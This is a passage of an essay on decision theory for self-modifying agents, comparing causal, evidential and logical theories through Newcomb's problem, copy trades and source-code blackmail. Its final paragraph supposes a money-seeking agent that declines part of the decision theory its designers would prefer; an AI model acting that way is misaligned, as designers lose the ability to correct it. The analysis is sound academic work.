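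Greene and others favour testing theories. Meacham, for instance, treats the greater wealth of a theory's followers as some reason to prefer it. But the result depends on when the experimenter assigns the theories. If she assigns them before the scan, the one-boxers get rich. If she assigns them at random after the scan, Omega's prediction is unrelated to the theory each person gets, and the two-boxers win by $1,000. Likewise, a CDT agent considering whether to rewrite itself favours one-boxing before a scan and two-boxing after it.

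Yudkowsky and Joyce could therefore agree that a CDT agent would have rewritten itself before a scan, that it refused to afterwards, and that it ended up with $1,000. They would also agree that an agent that would have rewritten itself even after the scan would have had $1,000,000. They disagree only about whether the refusal was a mistake. Joyce would say it wasn't, because by then nothing the agent could do would have caused it to have more. Yudkowsky would say it was, because Omega had predicted the result of the reasoning that led to the refusal, and box B would have been full if that reasoning had come out the other way.

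More evidence about who gets rich won't settle the dispute, because both sides already expect one-boxers to win more. It won't persuade the agent either, because the agent can predict exactly how much one-boxers will win and can explain their winnings the way Rachel explains Irene's.

Rachel's defence is that she couldn't choose her type on Monday, but an agent's designers do choose its type, usually before anyone has scanned it. Soares is willing to let causal theorists keep the word "rational", and asks how he should make decisions if all he wants is to succeed. Schwarz accepts that this is a sensible question for an engineer, but replies that the answer depends on whom the agent will meet, because someone might set out to punish agents that use functional decision theory and give CDT agents better options.

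## What the cases share, and which decision rules would remove the flaw

Whether a CDT agent protects itself by a rewrite depends on timing in much the same way in every case. The last column of the table compares the CDT agent with one that would have made the protective rewrite at the same point, assuming that the copies match exactly and that Omega and the blackmailer predict perfectly.

| Case | When the connection forms | When the agent can rewrite itself | What a CDT agent does | What it loses |
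|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade against a copy | At the copying | Before the copying | Becomes an agent that gives | Nothing |
| Trade against a copy | At the copying | After the copying | Leaves its code alone | $100 |
| Newcomb's problem | At an 8am scan | 7am | Becomes a one-boxer | Nothing |
| Newcomb's problem | At a 6am scan | 7am | Stays a two-boxer | $999,000 |
| Ordinary blackmail | At the theft of its code | Before the theft | Becomes a refuser | Nothing |
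| Ordinary blackmail | At the theft of its code | After the virus is in place | Stays a payer | $100 million |
| Retro blackmail | When programmers finish the original code | Any time after that | Rejects the patch | $100 million |
| Sale of two boxes | At the seller's prediction on Sunday | Saturday | Becomes an agent that declines | Nothing |
| Sale of two boxes | At the seller's prediction on Sunday | Monday | Becomes an agent that buys a box | 25 cents on average |

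In the rows where the agent loses nothing, its rewrite can still affect the copy, the prediction or the threat. In the other rows, the rewrite comes too late to do so. The amount at stake doesn't matter. The agent accepts a rewrite that saves it 25 cents on average and rejects a patch whose adopters end up $100 million richer.

One inequality covers the trade, Newcomb's problem and both kinds of blackmail. Count it as a good response if the copy gives, if Omega fills box B, or if the researcher holds back her virus. Let G be what a good response is worth to the agent, and c what the agent expects the protective behaviour to cost. If p₁ is the probability of a good response when the agent rewrites itself, and p₀ the probability when it doesn't, the rewrite pays if

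(p₁ − p₀) × G > c

In Newcomb's problem, G is $1,000,000 and c is $1,000. In the trade, G is $200 and c is $100. In the blackmail cases, G is $100 million and c is $50 million × (1 − p₁), because refusing costs extra only if the virus comes anyway.

Causal and logical decision theorists can both accept the inequality, but they disagree about p₁. A CDT agent calculates p₁ with a causal counterfactual, so once the connection has formed, p₁ equals p₀, the left side is zero, and the rewrite can't be worthwhile. An agent that counts logical connections puts p₁ − p₀ close to 1 when the copy or the prediction is accurate. A CDT agent's choice depends on whether it believes it can rewrite itself before the connection forms, so it may also rewrite itself if it doesn't know when a scan was made, or if it suspects that it is the researcher's simulation.

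The sale fits the pattern less well, because the buyer loses nothing by declining, whatever the seller has predicted. A CDT agent even foresees its loss in the sale, unless it can settle its choice in advance.

### Checking a rule by the same rule

Yudkowsky uses an example to help explain why the agent doesn't notice its late losses. An agent called Randy can press a brown button that pays $1,000 or an orange one that pays $10,000. The orange button also cancels a deposit of $1,000,000 that would otherwise reach Randy's account on Wednesday. Randy knows this, but for some reason it can't take the deposit into account when deciding, so it presses the orange button.

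Suppose Randy then reviews how it chooses buttons. If it can't take the deposit into account in the review either, it will again conclude that orange pays $9,000 more. Repeating the review or doing the sums more carefully won't help.

An agent can't discover what its decision rule leaves out by applying the same rule again. When a CDT agent evaluates a rewrite, it uses the same causal counterfactuals that it uses to evaluate a trade or a payment, so its review will miss anything important that those counterfactuals omit. A causal theorist will object that pressing the orange button cancels the deposit, whereas taking both boxes doesn't empty box B. That is a fair objection to using Randy as an argument for one-boxing, but it doesn't affect the point about reviews.

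The result is an unreported flaw. The agent's pattern of choice leaves it worse off than an agent that chooses otherwise, but by its own theory each choice is best and it has no reason to change. Causal theorists would dispute the word "flaw" but agree with the rest of the description.

### Evidential decision theory and the alphabet

EDT agents have unreported flaws too. In Yudkowsky's problem of the two sodas, one soda creates a hidden desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with $1,000,000. Before drinking, an EDT agent would rewrite itself to eat vanilla.

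Suppose its first chance to rewrite comes after the drink, and that the hidden desire influences this decision as strongly as it influences the choice of ice cream. Deciding to become a vanilla-eater would then be bad news about the soda. The agent values the rewrite at $101,000 and staying as it is at $900,000, so it would pay up to $799,000 to avoid a change that would in fact make it $1,000 richer. Here the EDT agent goes wrong by counting a connection that it would do better to ignore, whereas a CDT agent ignores some that it might do well to count.

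An EDT agent can also be too late to fix itself from the start. Yudkowsky describes a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum. Chewing gum helps everyone, cutting the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. An EDT agent that doesn't know whether it has the gene may still avoid gum, because chewing is a sign of having it. If the gene also inclines its carriers to rewrite themselves as gum-chewers, that rewrite is bad news at every moment of the agent's life, so the gene can keep an EDT agent from fixing itself, just as the original source code can for a CDT agent.

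An EDT agent can also get into trouble without any odd facts about its own desires. In a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail, an agent puts the chance of a company scandal at 0.4%, and the scandal would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million if she wrote to ask for it. She writes only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't. Her letter explains all this.

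Once the letter arrives, paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one, so an EDT agent pays $100 million to avoid the worse news. Counting the rare scandals, an agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million. The EDT agent would choose to become a refuser before the letter came, but afterwards it would calculate that the same change costs it $50 million. A CDT agent never pays, because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

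A theory can also pass its own check without being any good. Imagine an agent that always takes the first option in alphabetical order. If it has to choose a decision theory, then, as Arbital points out, it will prefer Alphabetical Decision Theory to the causal and logical kinds. Yudkowsky remarks in a footnote that such an agent would be wise to choose some other philosophy, but that none comes earlier in the alphabet. (Somebody could help it by naming a better theory after the aardvark.)

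An agent's approval of its own decision rule is weak evidence that the rule is good. Arbital compares this to maps of a city, which will agree with one another if they are accurate but can also agree when they are all wrong.

### Whether a theory has to recommend itself

Skyrms treated the choice of a decision procedure as a decision problem and applied the idea to a whole sequence of problems, which he called a world. Some theories recommend themselves for some worlds, and some recommend a rival.

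In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) defines a comprehensive strategy as one that assigns an available act to every decision problem an agent could face. A decision theory is self-recommending for an agent with given beliefs and values if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the theory ranks highest.

No theory can pass this test for every agent, and Meacham sets aside three kinds of failure that he thinks are harmless. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget it before she can bet, would rather be someone who always bets on heads. Someone who now values happiness, but expects to care only about money later, would rather not act on her later values. An alcoholic who enjoys her local bar's atmosphere would do best to go there and not drink, but she stays at home because she expects to give in. These failures come from a bad memory, a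 change of values or a weak will. A theory should recommend itself at least to agents who expect none of these.

A CDT agent that will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow wants to become a one-boxer even if it meets all these conditions: its memory is good, it will still want money, and it is sure to follow CDT.

Both standard theories fail even this restricted test. Meacham's example for EDT is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where a theory that always takes one box would do better by EDT's own measure. For CDT he uses a puzzle without a predictor, which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her and her place in Eden is worth 10, but she loses that place if she accepts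 infinitely many pieces.

Eve reasons about each piece separately. One piece can't make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she is better off eating it whatever she does about the others. She eats them all and ends up at −9. If she had stopped after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

Meacham treats a theory's failure to recommend itself as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another theory. That seems about right, but this test can reveal only flaws that show up in the theory's own calculations. In retro blackmail, a CDT agent that considers its strategies after its programmers have finished the code ranks paying above refusing. CDT therefore recommends itself in that problem, even though the agent loses $100 million.

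### Binding oneself early

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's fate on her inability to bind herself, not on decision theory. If she could bind herself at the first offer, she would commit to a finite number of pieces. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle. It says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

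Meacham rejects this principle, though it would be convenient for causal theorists. He compares it with a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus, where a man who settles on either city has reason to prefer the other. Some defenders reply that the man would have a stable choice, and would survive half the time, if he could pick a city by tossing a coin whose fall Death couldn't foresee. But the man in the story has no such coin, and giving him one changes the problem. Similarly, saying that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself only means that she would have been fine in a different situation.

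Meacham argues that some theories do help an agent that is unable to bind itself, including one of his own that tells the agent to act as it would have bound itself to act. If no theory could help such an agent, it would be unfair to hold the result against CDT in particular.

Although an agent with access to its own code can bind itself, the Binding Principle doesn't save CDT here, because the agent can't bind itself early enough to affect the prediction. In Meacham's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts before the agent is born. No commitment the agent makes can affect that prediction, so even a CDT agent with perfect powers of binding takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Anyone who accepts the principle must still count this result against CDT. Retro blackmail works in the same way, but the stakes are higher and there is a more plausible reason for somebody to have made a prediction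 from such old information.

Early predictions are less of a concern for people. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* argues that almost nobody has been predicting people closely enough to tell which decision theory their earlier selves would have adopted. A program whose developers keep old versions can't assume the same about its earlier selves.

Precommitment is the repair a CDT agent will most readily make unprompted, because it can calculate the benefits. But it first has to decide what to commit to, which is hard when it doesn't know which predictors it will meet. Schwarz gives the example of Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque one only if the player would take both boxes in the ordinary problem. Everybody takes both boxes in Revenge, so a committed one-boxer gets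 $1,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

Committing to one box in future is therefore worth $999,000 if the agent meets Omega and costs it $1,000,000 if it meets the demon. It should commit only if it thinks Omega is more likely than the demon by at least one part in a thousand. Schwarz sees no reason to expect one more than the other. A commenter on his post replies that people often offer opportunities to those they judge trustworthy, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare.

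The commenter is surely right about an agent that deals with lenders, employers or business partners. Revenge is also an unfair problem by Yudkowsky's definition, since the payoff depends on a choice the player doesn't face in it. But an agent deciding whether to bind itself has to consider everyone it might meet, including those who would pose unfair problems.

### Choosing a whole policy

An agent wouldn't need to bind itself in advance if it always acted as it would have bound itself to act. Meacham calls a theory of this kind cohesive decision theory. It scores a comprehensive strategy S as follows:

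CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Each w is a way the world might be, iu(w) is how much the agent initially valued w, and ic(w : S) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that the agent follows S. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and does what that strategy prescribes for its present situation. The rule has an evidential version, in which ic(w : S) is an ordinary conditional probability, and a causal version, in which it reflects only what following S would cause.

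The agent ignores its evidence only when it ranks strategies. The strategy it chooses can still use that evidence, by prescribing different acts for different observations ("take an umbrella if it looks like rain"). Soares and Fallenstein argue that an updateless agent, which also chooses whole policies, has an advantage because it can adopt the policy of responding to its observations in the usual way whenever that is best. An agent that always updates first can't adopt a different policy when that would be better.

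This rule handles ordinary blackmail. Refusing is the better policy when judged from before the theft, so the agent refuses even when it is looking at the virus. The agent also takes only one box if Omega scanned it at 6am, provided that its initial standpoint is earlier than the scan.

The approach can lead an agent to make a choice that it can see will harm it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* retells a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box is full of glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if he expected her to take the right-hand box, and he errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. The policy of taking the left-hand box almost certainly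 saves her the cleaning, because a predictor who foresaw that choice would have left the box empty. If this policy scores highest, an updateless agent takes the left-hand box even when it can see the bomb inside.

Most people would accept the glitter. As with the $1 blackmail demand, the error rate is too small for anyone's intuitions to be reliable, and the essay concedes that a real person in this position should seriously doubt what she has been told. But the case does show that a repaired agent must sometimes accept a terrible outcome for the sake of an advantage it can see it hasn't received. Meacham admits that cohesive theories have a milder problem. They would recommend that the alcoholic go to the bar, since the best strategy is to go there and not drink.

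It is also unclear which beliefs should count as initial. Meacham notes that an agent's very first beliefs are an arbitrary choice, and he prefers the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. The difference could be large for software. If a program came with the information that box B was full, it would believe this from the start, and under the evidential version it would then take both boxes.

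The two versions choose differently in retro blackmail. The researcher bases her prediction on the agent's original code, which the programmers finished before the agent ran, so the agent's choice of strategy cannot cause her to predict anything different. The causal version therefore pays, as updateless CDT does. The evidential version refuses, because adopting a strategy of refusing is strong evidence that the original code was that of an agent that refuses. But if a gene makes people adopt strategies that include chewing gum, the same reasoning leads the evidential version to avoid gum, however early the standpoint from which it chooses.

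In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett thinks that CDT is right to consider only causal dependence but gives the wrong answers when other parties predict or simulate the agent. Barnett proposes policy-based causal decision theory, which evaluates the agent's policy instead of its act.

Much then depends on when the policy exists, a question Barnett takes up. If the policy already exists when Omega makes its scan, setting it to "take one box" causes Omega to fill the box. In retro blackmail, setting the policy would have the same effect only if the policy existed before the programmers finished their code. There is no agent yet at that point, so it is hard to see how the policy could be the agent's.

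A CDT agent would adopt part of this repair on its own, because Son-of-CDT also sticks to a policy whatever it later observes. But the agent won't move the starting point back to the day it was made, since that would commit it to refusing blackmailers who already have its code.

### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Logical decision theory removes the deadline altogether. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which he proposed in 2009, combines the choice of whole policies with a second idea, that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with finding this second idea independently. In a slightly simplified form of Arbital's notation, the expected utility of a policy π is

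EU(π) = Σ P(Q = π ▷ o) × U(o)

Here Q is the agent's algorithm, and P(Q = π ▷ o) is the probability of outcome o supposing that Q outputs π. Instead of "Q = π", CDT's formula has "do(a)", which changes one physical act.

The formula doesn't include a date. If Q's output is to refuse, then the instance the researcher works out from the original code also refuses, so she leaves the virus alone and the agent loses nothing. The same reasoning applies to last night's backup and a 6am scan. A gene for throat abscesses doesn't depend on Q's output, so the agent chews gum.

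The difficulty is how to calculate with "▷". One method extends the causal graph by adding a node for Q's output, with arrows to the agent's act and to every copy and prediction, and then intervenes on that node as Pearl would. This works well if somebody has already drawn the right graph, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to draw one. A program would have to recognise its own algorithm even when that algorithm is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also need the right arrows for an opponent who makes the same choice as the program 80% of the time, and for a rival who has only a rough idea of how the program reasons. According to Arbital, the method probably can't represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

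The other method uses proofs. The agent starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some policy would lead to it. If it finds none, it moves to the next best. In retro blackmail the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. There is a proof that an agent that refuses to pay would lose nothing, and no such proof for an agent that pays, so the agent refuses. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because it has to locate them to find the proof.

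Soares and Fallenstein offer this as a definition of a good choice, not as a practical program. No computer can always determine whether a proof exists, and the method doesn't suit situations whose outcomes depend on chance. An agent using it can also do worse because it predicts others well. Suppose two players each write down a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars, unless the numbers add up to more than 10, when both get nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is a superb predictor writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing.

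The most basic problem is that anything follows from a contradiction. For example, a simple program might always choose "low", which is worth 1, although it could have chosen "medium" for 2 or "high" for 3. Because one can prove that the program doesn't choose "medium", it follows in ordinary logic that if it did, it would receive 3, or any other amount. An agent that uses the proof method to advise this program may therefore recommend "medium" as the best choice.

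The method doesn't make this mistake about itself. If it found a proof that it wouldn't choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, which is a contradiction. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein don't find this fully reassuring, because a general theory should also identify what would have been best for the simple program.

### Supposing something impossible

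Schwarz thinks this is a problem for functional decision theory whichever method it uses. If an algorithm takes one box, then "the algorithm takes both boxes" is false in the same way that "2 + 2 = 5" is false. He knows of no good model for supposing that such a statement is true.

In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, and accept whatever follows, including absurdities. Schwarz points out that agents who reasoned this way would have to conclude that if their algorithm took both boxes, box B would be empty, but also that it would contain $1,000,000 and a round square.

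He adds that the agent's probabilities would stop making sense. An agent that supposes a different output presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies the real output. It would then be certain of the premises of a valid proof and certain that the conclusion was false.

Another question is what else the agent should imagine changing when it imagines acting differently. Suppose its algorithm would refuse one blackmailer and pay another. When the agent imagines paying the first, should it still imagine paying the second? Schwarz warns that if it doesn't, it may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

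Schwarz's example of where this could lead is a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory he should have children, even though he already exists. A commenter objects that the father would have reasoned the same way about the grandfather, and so on back through the generations, which makes the story inconsistent. Schwarz replies that he never assumed the generations were certain to choose alike. The example is good but adds little to the bomb case, because anyone who thinks that agents should choose policies without regard to what they have observed has already accepted conclusions of this kind.

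CDT has a clearer procedure because an intervention, as Sjölander describes it, removes the one equation that determines a variable and sets the variable to a constant. A program's output has no single equation to remove, because it follows from the program's code and the rules of arithmetic, which every other program also uses.

Defenders of logical decision theory reply that people can reason about what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. An agent that hasn't finished deciding is in a similar position, since it doesn't yet know which of its possible outputs is the real one. Arbital adds that there are no counterfactual worlds to inspect, so a rule for imagining them can't be false in the way that a report can. Some rules are still more sensible than others. Someone who has to imagine that 91 is prime should at least treat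 it as prime in every calculation, and not as 7 × 13 in some of them. According to Arbital, a CDT agent makes that sort of mistake when it imagines its own algorithm giving one answer here and another in its copy.

Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine anything impossible. When they ask what would happen if an agent took one box, they imagine an agent whose decision procedure leads it to take one box. This is a good answer for Newcomb's problem, because a predictor can be wrong. It is less convincing for two exact copies, because the same procedure would have to produce two different results, unless one of the machines had a fault.

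He also suggests a way to avoid supposing something impossible. The agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act in this problem, which might easily have been true. In retro blackmail, this gives the desired answer as long as the agent also supposes that its original code, and therefore the prediction, was different. But the agent then needs a rule for what else in the past would have been different, such as what its programmers were trying to do.

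The problem still appears to be open. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help by giving probabilities to facts that an agent could in principle compute but hasn't. In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues still had no way to test such suppositions by experiment. Logicians call conditionals with impossible premises counterpossibles. They have long disagreed about whether all counterpossibles are trivially true, and they are still working on the subject, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). Knowing which counterpossibles are true would help, but an agent would also need probabilities for them and a way to recognise algorithms in the physical world.

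This is a serious gap, but it matters more for some cases than others. We can see without a general theory that two copies of one program will make the same trade. A designer could build an agent that handles exact copies and published source code correctly, and leave the harder cases until later.

### Who would install the repair

A CDT agent won't remove the rest of the flaw on its own. Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent that can rewrite itself would choose to imitate an agent that follows his timeless decision theory on a large class of problems. That is true of problems whose connections have yet to form when it rewrites itself. For the others, the agent would usually keep its old rule, as Son-of-CDT does. Even if logicians solved the problem of counterpossibles, it would still calculate that refusing a retro blackmailer loses money.

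An EDT agent would go somewhat further because it would accept the patch against retro blackmail if it hadn't yet seen the virus. But it would have unreported flaws of its own, and it might always avoid gum.

Soares and Fallenstein consider what designers could do if they had to build an advanced system before anyone had a satisfactory decision theory. They could ask the system to work out which decision theory people would have wanted given more time to think. The system would have to use its existing decision procedure to do this, so the designers would need to trust that procedure at least for that task.

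The result for a CDT agent would depend on its goals. If it wanted only money, it might correctly work out that its designers would have preferred a logical decision theory, but still decline to install the part about old source code because it expected that part to lose it money. If it wanted to be the kind of system its designers would have chosen, it could install the whole theory, because it can cause its decision procedure to be replaced.
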